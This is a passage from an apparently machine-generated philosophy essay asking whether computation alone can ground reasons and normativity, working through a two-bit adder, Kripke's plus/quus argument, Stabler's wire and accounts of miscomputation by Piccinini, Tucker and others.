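# Can computation alone ground reasons and normativity?

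## What the question asks

Normativity is what distinguishes claims about what someone ought to do, or has reason to do, from claims about what is merely so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* opens by contrasting the plain fact that you have already had two Dr. Peppers with the thought that you shouldn't have another, which is supposed to guide you. Computation is the transformation of inputs into outputs by a rule that depends only on the form of the states involved. The question is whether such a process could make it the case, without help from designers, desires or anything else, that something ought to be one way and not another. A related question that tends to come up alongside it is whether a system that only computes could act for reasons.

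Work on these questions comes from the philosophy of computation, from metaethics (the study of what moral and other normative claims are about, and whether any of them are true) and from a long debate over what it takes to follow a rule. Finlay (2019) argues in *Defining Normativity* that the word "normative" has several senses, which are similar enough to have confused the debate.

### A two-bit adder

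A two-bit adder is a small enough machine to describe completely. It takes two numbers from 0 to 3 and gives their sum, a number from 0 to 6. Write the inputs with two binary digits each, a1 a0 and b1 b0, and the output with three, s2 s1 s0. Four rules then do all the work:

```
s0 = 1 if exactly one of a0, b0 is 1; otherwise 0
c  = 1 if both a0 and b0 are 1; otherwise 0        (the carry)
s1 = 1 if an odd number of a1, b1, c are 1; otherwise 0
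s2 = 1 if at least two of a1, b1, c are 1; otherwise 0
```

In binary, 3 + 1 is 11 + 01. The right-hand digits are both 1, so s0 is 0 and the carry is 1. The next column has 1, 0 and the carry, so s1 is 0 and s2 is 1. The output is 100, which is binary for 4. The rules don't refer to quantities, and they would apply in the same way if 11 stood for three votes or didn't stand for anything.

Addition, restricted to these inputs, is a mathematical function that pairs each of the sixteen possible inputs with one output. It takes no time and has no purpose. The four rules are one way of computing it, and a table with sixteen rows would be another. The circuit, by contrast, is hardware in which, say, five volts on a wire counts as 1 and zero volts as 0. Physical computation occurs when a concrete system, such as a circuit or a brain, carries out a computation.

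On the simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, the circuit carries out the rules when its physical states map onto the states in the computational description and its physical changes mirror the computational ones. So whenever the four input wires carry the voltages for 11 and 01, the three output wires must settle at high, low, low, and the other fifteen inputs must also produce the right outputs. Such mappings may be too easy to find. Kersten (2026) remarks in a book review, *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini’s The Physical Signature of Computation*, that the difference between a laptop and a rock is harder to justify than one might expect.

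"Function" has a second meaning, which causes trouble here. The teleological function of a part or system is what it is for, so it can fail at it. A heart that stops pumping has failed in this sense, but a mathematical function can't fail. Suppose the adder's carry wire breaks and c stays at 0. Now 3 + 1 comes out as 010, which is 2. No physical law has been broken, and the damaged circuit still computes some mathematical function, just not addition. Anyone who calls the 2 an error is assuming that the circuit was for adding. Given that assumption, the 2 is a miscomputation, which means that the computation itself went wrong. An intact adder that receives a 3 when there were only two apples in the basket gives a wrong total for the apples, but it has not miscomputed.

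### Standards and reasons

A standard is anything that sorts performances into correct and incorrect, such as a recipe or the rule "The output must be the sum of the inputs." Very little is needed to be a standard in this sense. In *Authoritative Normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) count one that requires people to wink every thirty seconds for a week, whether or not anybody has ever adopted it. They use "generic normativity" for the normativity that any standard has simply because things can conform to it or fail to.

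Some activities have standards by their nature. Someone who moves chess pieces around with no regard for the rules isn't playing chess, even badly. Similarly, philosophers call an aim constitutive if something must have it to count as the kind of thing it is. Many hold, for example, that a state of mind that didn't aim at truth would not be a belief.

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or attitude. A motivating reason is the consideration, good or bad, for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor (a finance minister) who is thinking about a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it. An honest Chancellor may introduce the tax because of that fact, which is then also the motivating reason. A corrupt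 Chancellor may introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, even though the normative reason for the tax is still the reduction in obesity.

Normative reasons can lose to other reasons. That a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and that it will embarrass someone may be a stronger reason to keep quiet. On the usual view they are also facts, which means that a person can have one without knowing it. Judith Thomson imagined a freak coincidence in which flipping your light switch will cause a flash next door and badly burn your neighbour. You have no way of finding this out, yet the burn seems to count heavily against flipping the switch. (Some philosophers resist this, and say that only facts within a person's reach bear on what she ought to do.)

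*Robust vs Formal Normativity II* (Howard and Laskowski, 2025) compares a rule of chess with a reason not to drive drunk. The rules of chess forbid moving a pawn three spaces, which is a reason of a sort not to do it, but if someone's life somehow depended on the move, it would be silly to hesitate. A player who loses interest in chess can ignore its rules, but a driver cannot dismiss the chance of killing a pedestrian that way. McPherson and Plunkett sharpen the contrast with a case in which a woman is playing in a tournament when the hall catches fire. A spectator following online comments that she ought to sacrifice her bishop, since that forces checkmate. This is true as a remark about chess, but what she really ought to do is leave the building.

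A standard has authoritative normativity if it settles what one really ought to do. Howard and Laskowski think that the category serves no useful purpose, and other philosophers deny that anything falls under it.

A standard can apply to people regardless of what they want and still have no authority over them. Philippa Foot showed this, and McPherson and Plunkett illustrate it with a treehouse. Seven-year-old Lyra has decreed that everyone in her treehouse must wear a hat at all times. An adult who puts her bare head in to announce dinner has broken the rule, even if she doesn't care about it, but the rule has no authority over her. Likewise, the fact that a circuit executes an instruction without exception does not by itself give the instruction authority.

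### Grounding a norm and representing one

Grounding a fact means making it the case, as opposed to representing it or being evidence for it. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* is a bowl that is brittle in virtue of the ionic bonds between its atoms. A chemist's report may describe the bonds accurately and give excellent evidence that the bowl is brittle, but the bowl would be just as brittle without the report.

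Finlay draws the same distinction between two uses of "normative". Calling a fact normative ascribes some special property to it, while calling a sentence or thought normative often means only that it is about such a fact. He compares the word "mythological", since language about mythology need not itself be a myth. Similarly, a string of symbols can be about what people ought to do without making it true that they ought to do anything.

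Tax software represents tax law, but its output is not the reason anyone owes tax. The French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, and according to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), the French tax authority has had to calculate from it what each taxpayer owes, using a program written in a custom language from 1990. The paper warns that the system may contain bugs, and this warning would make no sense if taxpayers owed whatever amount the program produced.

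When two programs give different answers, people look outside both to find out which is right. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for statutes, which its designers tested on French family benefits. Their version differed from one in an existing package, OpenFisca, because of article L755-12 of the Social Security Code, which exempts single-child families in overseas territories from the income cap. Which program was newer or faster had no bearing on what such a family was due. Lawyers and programmers write Catala code together, with the legal text next to its translation, but *CUTECat* (2024) still counts each translation as a legal interpretation, which can be erroneous.

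In an American tax case, for example, a couple named Busch paid $21,201.25 in deductible mortgage interest and typed that amount into their tax software, which lost the decimal point and recorded $2,120,125. Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen But a Two Million Dollar Difference in Mortgage Interest* reports that they conceded the extra tax and contested only the penalty. In the opinion, which Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple’s Penalty Defense* reproduces, they blamed the software and argued that honest mistakes happen. They did not claim that the figure on the return had reduced what they owed.

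A legislature could enact that each person owes exactly what the official program prints. The output would then help to determine the debt, even if the program had a bug. But it would do so because of the enactment, and the same program running on a hobbyist's laptop in another country would create no debts. So the case shows that a computation can be part of what grounds a norm once something else has given it that role, not that computation can ground a norm on its own.

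Even the enactment may leave the authoritative question open. *Authority of Formality* groups the law with etiquette and the rules of pool, as standards that matter to us but do not by their nature provide reasons. If that is right, what a person legally owes does not by itself settle whether she really ought to pay, though she may have plenty of good reasons to.

### The fully informed processor and the three questions

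A tax program contains very little information, and that might be its only shortcoming. To test this, imagine a fully informed processor, a system that stores every non-normative fact and derives what follows from those facts. We don't assume that it has any ends or concerns. Its data include how many people drunk drivers kill, what every parliament has enacted, what every human being believes about right and wrong, and the facts about the switch and the neighbour.

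The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes objective reasons, roughly, as considerations that an informed adviser would take into account, and an adviser is trying to help somebody. The proviso about ends matters because if we imagine the processor as a well-read adviser, we give it a concern for the client, and perhaps for the neighbour too, that its description doesn't include. The processor can work out that the bareheaded adult broke Lyra's rule, since that follows from the rule and the bare head. It is much less clear whether it could also work out that the neighbour's burns are a reason to leave the switch alone.

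With these terms in place, the title question comes apart into three.

The correctness question is whether computation fixes a standard of correctness, and the adder with the broken wire raises it. Something has to make 2 the wrong output, and the candidates include the circuit's physical organisation, its history and the engineers' intentions. If the engineers' intentions alone make 2 wrong, the standard comes from outside the computation. The adder would have a goal of its own only if that goal were inherent, meaning that it came from the adder's own nature or organisation and not from a designer, user or observer.

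The reasons question is whether such a standard gives anyone normative reasons. Even if 4 is simply the correct output for this circuit, it is still fair to ask why anyone, including the circuit, should care. Lyra's hat rule sorts visitors into correct and incorrect with complete precision.

The response question is whether a pure processor could respond to reasons that have some other source. This would require reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise normative reasons and to vary what one does as they vary. Doing what a reason favours is not enough. The corrupt Chancellor does that with her sugar tax, but she would keep the tax if it stopped reducing obesity and went on enriching her husband. Philosophers of action still dispute what more responding to a reason involves.

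A person can answer no to the correctness question, no to the reasons question and yes to the response question. She might think that 2 is the wrong output only because engineers built the circuit to add, and that no standard of that sort gives anyone a reason to do anything. She might still think that another creature's pain is a reason to help it, because of what pain is like, and that it would be a reason even if nobody had ever built a computer. These views leave open which systems can detect pain and act accordingly. She may also hold that a processor responds to a reason when it registers the pain, weighs it against other considerations and changes course when the pain stops. Similarly, a working adder gives 4 for 3 + 1, though no adder makes it true that 3 + 1 is 4.

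An opponent of this combination could object that only a system with an inherent goal can respond to reasons. If processing alone never supplies an inherent goal, then no pure processor can respond to reasons, and she must withdraw her yes. The premise may well be true, but it is an additional claim about what responding requires, and she can reject it while keeping both noes.

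## What fixes the function a machine computes?

The damaged adder's output of 2 is an error only if something determines that the circuit was computing addition. The obvious candidate is the machine's behaviour, both what it has done and what it would do with other inputs.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument that behaviour doesn't settle which function a machine computes. Kripke drew the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings and used the example of a person doing sums. The version for machines is easier to follow after the original.

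### Plus and quus

Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, and 57 is just a convenient one.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic now claims that you have made a mistake, because by "+" you have always meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

```
x quus y = x + y   if x and y are both below 57
         = 5       otherwise
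```

Since 68 is not below 57, 68 quus 57 is 5. If you wanted to go on using "+" as you had before, you should have answered 5.

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and disputes only whether you meant addition by "+". She also grants that you perfectly remember everything you have ever done or thought. Kripke agrees that her suggestion that you meant quus is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and all the sums you have ever done fit quus as well as they fit plus.

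You might reply that you learned a method, not just a list of answers. To add x and y, you count out x marbles, count out y marbles, push the two heaps together and count them all. The sceptic will ask what you meant by "count". Perhaps you meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless it was made by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more items. In that case, the answer is 5.

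Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke's paradox and the Church-Turing thesis*, notes that the sceptic can raise the same doubt about a computer's most basic instructions. For example, "scan symbol" might mean "squan symbol", which is to scan the symbol unless it is 57, and in that case to answer 5. Writing the program out in smaller steps doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret those steps too.

### What you would have said

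A machine's instructions cause it to act, so it doesn't have to interpret them. This suggests looking at dispositions, which are tendencies to react in certain ways, as a glass tends to break when dropped. You would say 125 if someone asked you for 68 + 57, even if nobody ever has. Perhaps meaning plus by "+" is just being disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke raises three objections to this.

The finitude objection is that your dispositions cover only finitely many sums. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to give their sums. If we redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers, your dispositions fit both functions again. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is finite too, yet it is disposed to break in infinitely many places and at infinitely many angles. But Boghossian (2015) points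 out in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?* that the glass would break in all those cases just as it is, whereas you would need a different brain and a far longer life to add the enormous numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) similarly notes that you could beat Magnus Carlsen at chess if you had a brain the size of the universe, but that this doesn't give you the potential to become world champion.

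The error objection is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. The same encyclopedia entry describes Smith, who never carries when she adds, like the adder with the broken carry wire, and so gives 28 for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith is adding badly. But if her dispositions fix what she means, she means a function for which 28 is correct, and she has made no mistake.

The normativity objection is that a disposition concerns what you will say, while meaning plus concerns what you should say. If you mean plus, you should answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, even if you are tired and will answer 115.

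Boghossian doubts that the normativity objection works. Calling 115 incorrect may mean only that it isn't the value of the function, which involves no "ought" in the strict sense. He puts more weight on finitude. If he is right about it, a complete description of your dispositions would still leave open which function you mean. For the adder, we can leave aside whether an incorrect output breaches any real obligation, since we are only looking for a standard in the generic sense. Finitude and error are already obstacles to finding one.

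Kripke rejected the claim that nobody ever means anything as self-defeating. On the solution he credits to Wittgenstein, other people are entitled to say that you mean plus as long as your answers agree with theirs often enough. The standard then depends on a community and can't come from one person's processing alone.

### A machine that fell from the sky

Kripke applied the argument to computers in a long footnote to the book and then in lectures in 1984. Burgess's *Kripke on Functionalism* (2016) describes the lectures based on a transcript. Kripke's target was functionalism, the view that a mental state, like a step in a program, is defined by its role in a system. On the simplest version, to multiply in your head is to run a multiplication routine on your brain.

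No machine with a fixed amount of memory can multiply numbers of every length, though it can add them if it receives them a column at a time, since it only has to remember the carry. A functionalist can appeal to Turing machines, which have unlimited memory, but these are abstract objects, and anything engineers build from such a design will eventually run out of memory or break. Burgess defines "nultiplication", which gives the product for inputs below N and 0 otherwise, where N is a power of ten larger than the number of particles in the visible universe. A calculator with room for only ten digits can't take inputs that large, so its outputs fit both multiplication and nultiplication. If a computer can take them, the same argument works with a larger N.

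Kripke argues that we can't show that a calculator computes multiplication by saying it would give the product of any two numbers if it never malfunctioned. A transistor's overheating is a physical event, but whether it is a malfunction depends on what the machine was supposed to do. Strictly, a machine malfunctions *as an implementation of a certain program*, and the same machine may be working perfectly as an implementation of another one. Burgess considers this the most important point in the lecture.

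We tend not to notice this because people designed our calculators and we can find out what they intended. If a calculator fell from the sky, we would have no designer to ask. Functionalists are in that position with the brain, unless they think a god designed it and has told us what it is for. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes the difficulty as a circle. We have to idealise a machine's behaviour by setting its breakdowns aside before we can know which function it computes, but we can't identify the breakdowns without already knowing the function.

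### Stabler's wire

The computer scientist Edward Stabler heard one of Kripke's talks and thought there was a way out of the circle. Stabler (1987) argues in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that the standard account of computing needs only a minor addition. His example is a simple conductor, which voltage pulses enter at one end and leave at the other. If n pulses stand for the number n, the conductor computes the identity function, which returns every number unchanged.

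Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, quotes Stabler's definition in full. A system computes a function f if it meets two conditions:

- There is a way of reading its input states as arguments of f and its output states as values of f.
- Physical laws guarantee that, in certain circumstances and if the system operated normally for long enough, each input would lead to the output that f assigns to it.

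The addition is the clause about normal operation. It lets a wire compute identity even though the wire will wear out one day.

Ramos-Díaz asks us to suppose that the wire can carry at most 10 pulses, and that nothing comes out if more than 10 go in. He then introduces a rival function, "quidentity". In a slightly corrected form it compares with identity like this:

| Pulses in | Identity | Quidentity | What comes out of the wire |
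|---|---|---|---|
| n, from 0 to 10 | n | n | n pulses |
| n, 11 or more | n | 0 | nothing |

(His own definition already gives 0 at 10, where the wire still passes all ten pulses, so the change has to come at 11.)

The wire may be a limited identity device or a faultless quidentity device. Ramos-Díaz imagines taking it to a Twin Earth where people regard quidentity as the normal function and judge the wire an excellent quidentity device, though nothing inside it has changed. A more familiar case is a thin wire that melts above ten amps. It is a bad cable but a good fuse, and examining the metal will not show which it is.

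Stabler's clause about normal operation was supposed to establish that the wire computes the identity function. Following Buechner, Ramos-Díaz objects that "normal" has two meanings. If the wire operates normally whenever it is undamaged and behaves as its physical make-up leads us to expect, it is operating normally when it stops at 10. If it operates normally only when it does what it should, we need to know the rule before we can tell whether it is operating normally. Stabler could imagine a thicker wire that carries 11 pulses, but that is a different device, and an engineer on Twin Earth would say that the extra copper made it malfunction.

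### Testing the premises

Ramos-Díaz uses the wire in an argument against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. It has four premises:

1. Physical machines carry out logical or mathematical rules.
2. If a machine carries out such a rule, it does so solely in virtue of its physical properties.
3. Nothing can carry out incompatible rules at the same time and in the same respect.
4. Physical properties alone cannot exclude incompatible rules.

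From 2 and 4 he infers that a machine that carries out one rule also carries out other rules incompatible with it. This contradicts 3, so he rejects 2. He adds that humans plainly follow definite rules, and concludes that their minds cannot be wholly physical.

Premise 4 isn't enough to support the inference. The metal in a coin doesn't rule out its having been a gift, but it doesn't follow that the coin was a gift. Ramos-Díaz needs the stronger claim that any physical facts sufficient for one rule would be equally sufficient for its rival. The wire example makes this plausible for facts about the wire itself. It gives much less support for the claim about facts in the surroundings, because engineers on Earth and Twin Earth differ in their training, their habits and presumably their brains, and physicalists would count these as physical differences too.

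Ramos-Díaz means his argument to cover such facts. He replies that if the designers' intentions are physical, they need interpretation as much as the wire does, and only something non-physical could end the regress. But this assumes that Kripke's argument defeats every physical account of what people mean, which a physicalist will dispute.

Premise 3 depends on what carrying out a rule involves. If the machine's behaviour only has to match the rule for inputs the machine can handle, then the wire can carry out two rules by matching both up to 10, just as one street can be part of two bus routes. A contradiction arises only if carrying out a rule also settles the correct output for inputs the machine can't handle, because 11 pulses ought then to yield 11 pulses under identity and none under quidentity. Ramos-Díaz has this stronger sense in mind, but it makes premise 1 doubtful, because a physicalist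 can deny that a piece of wire ever carried out a rule about 11 pulses. He argues that denying the existence of mathematical rules altogether would undermine science, but the physicalist needs to deny only that wires follow infinite rules, which would do much less damage.

So the argument gives good grounds for thinking that the facts inside the wire don't settle whether stopping at 10 is a failure. This is already a problem for anyone who hoped that computation could supply a standard without help from designers or users, though the argument as it stands doesn't refute physicalism.

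### Rocks and walls

Some philosophers have argued that a physical system computes far more than two rival functions. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and rules for moving between them.

An ordinary rock can be matched to an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock's surroundings constantly warm it, cool it and pull on it, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If its states in four successive minutes are r1, r2, r3 and r4, we can define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4". The rock has then gone through A, B, A, B, as the automaton requires, and similar definitions will match it to any other sequence.

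John Searle made a similar argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. If mappings are this easy to find, the broken adder and the table it stands on are both adding under some mapping.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that Putnam's argument fails because implementation is a much stricter relation than Putnam assumed. An automaton has rules for what would happen from every state, but Putnam labels only the states the rock actually went through. If someone had kicked the rock in the second minute, it would have gone into a state with no label. So the mapping has to hold for counterfactual cases, meaning those that could have arisen but didn't.

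Chalmers shows that counterfactuals aren't enough, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial inside it could satisfy them for any automaton without inputs. He therefore considers automata whose states have several parts, such as the adder, whose state includes a0, b0 and the carry. Each part of the state must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and those physical parts must affect one another as the automaton's rules require. In a working adder, the carry wire goes high when the wires for a0 and b0 are both high, and would have stayed low if either had been low. A rock is very unlikely to have parts that are all connected in this way.

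This seems a good answer to Putnam, and Ramos-Díaz is willing to assume that the triviality problem has a solution. But the answer doesn't help with quidentity. People on Earth and Twin Earth can agree about the wire's parts, their causal connections and what it would do with 11 pulses, and still disagree about whether it would be failing.

Searle accepted that stricter definitions of computation might rule out counting a wall as running WordStar. His deeper claim was that physics alone doesn't make anything a 0 or a 1. Five volts is a 1 because somebody treats it as a 1, much as a piece of paper is money because people treat it as money. On this view, even an intricate machine computes only relative to an observer.

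### One gate, two functions

A single logic gate illustrates what Searle had in mind. Suppose that a gate's output is high when both of its inputs are high, and low otherwise. The table gives its behaviour in volts and then under two ways of assigning digits:

| Inputs | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
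| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high voltage counts as 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage counts as 0, the same gate computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Similarly, if five volts counts as 0 on every wire of the two-bit adder, the undamaged circuit adds the two inputs and then adds 1. The voltages that represented 3 + 1 = 4 now represent inputs of 0 and 2 and an output of 3.

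This ambiguity remains even though the table lists all four cases. Chalmers's conditions don't remove it, since the two readings share every cause and effect. One reasonable response is that the gate really computes the pattern of voltages, and that AND and OR are two descriptions of that pattern.

This response mostly works for finding errors. Suppose that both inputs are high and the output is low. If high is 1, the gate is read as an AND gate and has given 0 for 1 and 1. If high is 0, it is read as an OR gate and has given 1 for 0 and 0. The output is wrong on either reading, so the choice of digits affects what the output means but not whether the gate has failed. However, this assumes that the gate is supposed to produce the pattern in the table, and nothing about the digits explains why it is.

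### Idealising the machine

Several philosophers have tried to explain how a limited and fallible thing could have the disposition to add. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird examine a proposal by C. B. Martin and John Heil that relies on masks. A mask stops a disposition from showing without removing it, as packing material can stop a fragile glass from breaking. Similarly, you might be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers, even though distraction, poor memory and eventually death mask that disposition.

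A sudden noise that makes you drop a carry can be treated as masking your disposition to add. Handfield and Bird argue that built-in, permanent limitations can't be treated this way. In their example, Joon can't digest lactose and takes the enzyme lactase with his milk. He is still lactose intolerant, and the enzyme masks it. Jim's body makes its own lactase, and nobody would say that he is lactose intolerant with a built-in mask, because he isn't lactose intolerant at all. A limited memory and a limited lifespan are also built in, so someone who has them lacks the disposition to add very long numbers.

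Defenders of dispositions could respond that a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display has a processor disposed to add, and that its other parts mask this disposition, since the processor could handle longer numbers with a bigger display and more memory. But processors wear out too, and a processor that adds only one pair of digits at a time needs memory to add longer numbers at all. It is also unclear why the processor's disposition should determine what the calculator computes, rather than the different disposition of the processor together with its limited memory. Handfield and Bird call this the privileging problem. They think it may have a solution, possibly an evolutionary one, but that defenders of dispositions have yet to offer it.

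Another strategy is to specify normal conditions without mentioning the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version by Jared Warren, on which a person means plus if she reliably gives the sum when she is clear-headed. Being clear-headed requires that she not be drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering chemicals, and being reliable requires that her proportion of wrong answers tend to zero as she answers more questions. This isn't circular, but Smith might forget to carry even when she is sober and well rested. Someone could also mean a function like quus and reliably give the sum by mistake. It is hard to exclude that person without adding the condition that she must mean plus.

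The conditions also vary from one kind of adder to another. Boghossian suggests that Jabba the Hutt might do his best arithmetic without sleep and in a noisy room. A manufacturer's data sheet gives a machine's temperatures and voltages in purely physical terms, but the range it gives is the one in which the product does what the manufacturer wants. The thin wire's normal range would end at ten amps if it were sold as a cable, but melting at eleven would be normal if it were sold as a fuse.

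David Lewis proposed that when use fits two functions, the more natural one is the correct interpretation. This requires neither masks nor normal conditions. He thought adding was more natural than "quadding" because someone who quadds has to switch to doing something else when the numbers get large. Critics object that the proposal makes it mysterious how people know what they mean without investigating which functions are natural. That objection doesn't apply to a calculator, which doesn't need to know what it computes.

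Boghossian's worry is more serious here. He sees no single notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Fuses are also a problem for the proposal. Carrying every current is presumably more natural than carrying only currents up to ten amps, so the proposal would imply that every fuse is a poor cable.

### Settling for the finite function

It may be better to deny that the pulse wire computes an infinite function. On this proposal, it computes only the function it exhibits, which returns 0 to 10 unchanged and gives no output for anything larger. The two-bit adder already computes a finite function. It has sixteen possible inputs, so once we know its output for each, no input remains on which a rival function could differ. The finitude objection therefore doesn't arise, and a physicalist can say exactly which facts fix the function.

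If a machine's actual dispositions fix the function it computes, the machine can never make a mistake. Handfield and Bird note that a person cannot break a rule that exactly matches her actual dispositions, since each apparent slip becomes part of the rule. With its carry wire broken, the adder still gives the right sum for twelve of its sixteen inputs, but its answer is 2 too low for the other four (1 + 1, 1 + 3, 3 + 1 and 3 + 3). On this view, it now computes, without error, a different function, which gives 2 less than the sum when both numbers are odd and the sum otherwise.

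A defender of the finite function can allow for some errors by defining the function by what the machine does most of the time. An occasional glitch, such as a stray pulse flipping a digit, would then be an error. But if a broken wire produces the same wrong answer every time, that answer would still count as correct.

She could also say that the machine's behaviour when new permanently fixes the function, so that the adder miscomputes once the wire has broken. That gives the right result for this adder, although she would have to explain why the first day should count for more than the hundredth. It gives the wrong result for a circuit that left the factory with a broken carry wire. That circuit was never disposed to give 4 for 3 + 1, but a customer who ordered an adder could reasonably return it as faulty.

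## What makes a computation an error?

Someone else might be glad to have the customer's faulty circuit, especially if the damage were slightly worse. Suppose that the second carry line is broken too. This is the wire that delivers s2, the left-hand digit of the sum, and it now stays at 0. The adder's four rules shrink to three:

```
s0 = 1 if exactly one of a0, b0 is 1; otherwise 0
s1 = 1 if exactly one of a1, b1 is 1; otherwise 0
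s2 = 0
```

Engineers call this function bitwise exclusive-or (XOR). It compares the two inputs column by column and puts a 1 wherever the digits differ. For 11 and 01 it gives 010, so the circuit still gives 2 for 3 + 1. The circuit is wrong for seven of its sixteen possible inputs if we treat it as an adder, but for none of them if we treat it as an XOR circuit.

XOR is useful because its output is all 0s exactly when the two inputs match. Suppose a locksmith needs a part that compares an entered code with the stored one. She buys working adders and cuts both carry lines in each. Her circuits now work like the customer's broken adder, and they also give 010 for 11 and 01. The customer gets a wrong answer, but the locksmith correctly learns that the two codes differ in the left-hand digit.

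### Other things that go wrong

In *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo illustrates miscomputation with a word processor whose internal defect makes it display "s" when someone presses the "a" key. The program still turns key presses into letters, but it turns this one into the wrong letter.

Misrepresentation differs from miscomputation. Gualtiero Piccinini, in *The Importance of Miscomputation*, points out that each can occur without the other. The adder that received a 3 when there were two apples in the basket gave a false total without miscomputing. Conversely, suppose two baskets hold one apple each, and a faulty camera counts three in the first. The broken adder receives 3 and 1 and miscomputes their sum as 2, which is the true number of apples.

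Some hardware failures stop a computation. Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, says that "to miscompute is to compute", so a machine with a broken battery doesn't miscompute. An earlier draft, Tucker's *Miscomputing Individualistically*, gives the case of a machine that has power but a dead input component, which doesn't miscompute either. Such failures don't always show up as a missing output. When the adder has no power, its output wires sit at zero volts, which reads as 000, the right answer for 0 + 0. Tucker's test is whether changing the inputs changes the outputs. It doesn't in the adder without power, but in the adder with broken carry lines, changing the first input from 11 to 10 changes the output from 010 to 011.

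If a programmer wants the total of three prices but writes a program that adds only the first two, the machine can work perfectly and still give the wrong total. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this a miscomputation. *Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) classifies errors by the level of design or implementation at which they arise, and treats malfunction as only one type. In *Mechanistic miscomputation*, Dewhurst replied that somebody else's error cannot make a physically sound machine miscompute.

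Piccinini is more inclusive, and recognises five notions of miscomputation, which Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, sets out. Each of them could lead to 2 as the answer to 3 + 1:

| What has gone wrong | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| The design doesn't do what the designer intended | She thinks addition needs no carries, and draws a circuit without them |
| The circuit doesn't match the blueprint | The factory leaves out the carry lines |
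| The circuit no longer works as the factory built it | The carry lines break after a year |
| The program is wrong | It adds each column separately on a sound adder and discards the carries |
| The user makes a mistake | She wants a sum but selects the XOR instruction |

Only the third is what Dewhurst calls an operational malfunction. He counts the others as design errors, in a broad sense of "design". But it would be odd to reserve "miscomputation" for things that break. Piccinini's own example is the arithmetic flaw in Intel's Pentium processor, which led to a recall. That flaw was in the design, so undamaged chips had it too.

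### Machines with the function of computing

Piccinini thinks that the simple mapping account can count few computations as errors, because some mapping will always fit. If the carry lines in an adding circuit break, for example, the circuit now fits XOR instead of addition.

Piccinini's own account begins with mechanisms, which are sets of parts whose organised activities produce some phenomenon. But something can be a mechanism without being capable of error. Coelho Mollo explains in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?* that the water cycle is a mechanism and warmer oceans can alter it, but the change isn't a failure because the water cycle isn't for anything. Piccinini therefore defines a physical computing system as a mechanism with teleological functions, one of which is to perform computations. The customer's circuit has failed because it is for adding, but the locksmith's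 hasn't, since it is for comparing codes.

Coelho Mollo asks whether anything could have the function of computing. Computation is medium-independent, which means that its parts can be made of anything that can vary in the right ways. You could build an adder out of beer tins, with a tin in a certain place as 1 and an empty space as 0. A corkscrew can also be made of various materials, but it has to be rigid enough to pull a cork. Teleological functions seem to depend on physical details like this. On the main theories, a heart is for pumping because pumping blood, a particular physical substance, helps an animal or helped its ancestors. It is hard to see how effects like these could give anything a function defined without reference to any particular material.

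If we dropped medium-independence, any system whose function is to transform physical quantities in some regular way would count as computing. A thermometer would then be a computer, since it turns the average energy of molecules into the height of a column of mercury.

Coelho Mollo's solution for machines is that engineers start from a blueprint of logic gates and then choose materials to fit it. The adder's rules came first, and copper wire was a convenient way to carry them out. The engineers intend something medium-independent, so the function their intentions confer can be medium-independent too.

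Brains have no engineers, so his argument about them relies on functionalism. If thinking depends only on the pattern of causes and effects in the brain, then that pattern is what helps the animal, and a brain made of something else with the same pattern would help it equally (apart from any differences in speed and size). He accepts that this part of the argument depends on functionalism being true. The part about machines seems secure, but there the function comes from people who already know what they want the machine to compute.

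### What the circuit does and what it should do

If the adder is for adding, it fails at its function when its carry lines break. But it fails at the same function when its battery dies, and then it isn't miscomputing. Tucker objects that Piccinini counts every malfunction of a computing mechanism as a miscomputation. To explain miscomputation properly, we need three things:

- an account of computational behaviour, which tells us what function, if any, the system is computing
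- an account of computational norms, which tells us what function it should be computing
- an explanation of how the behaviour can deviate from the norms

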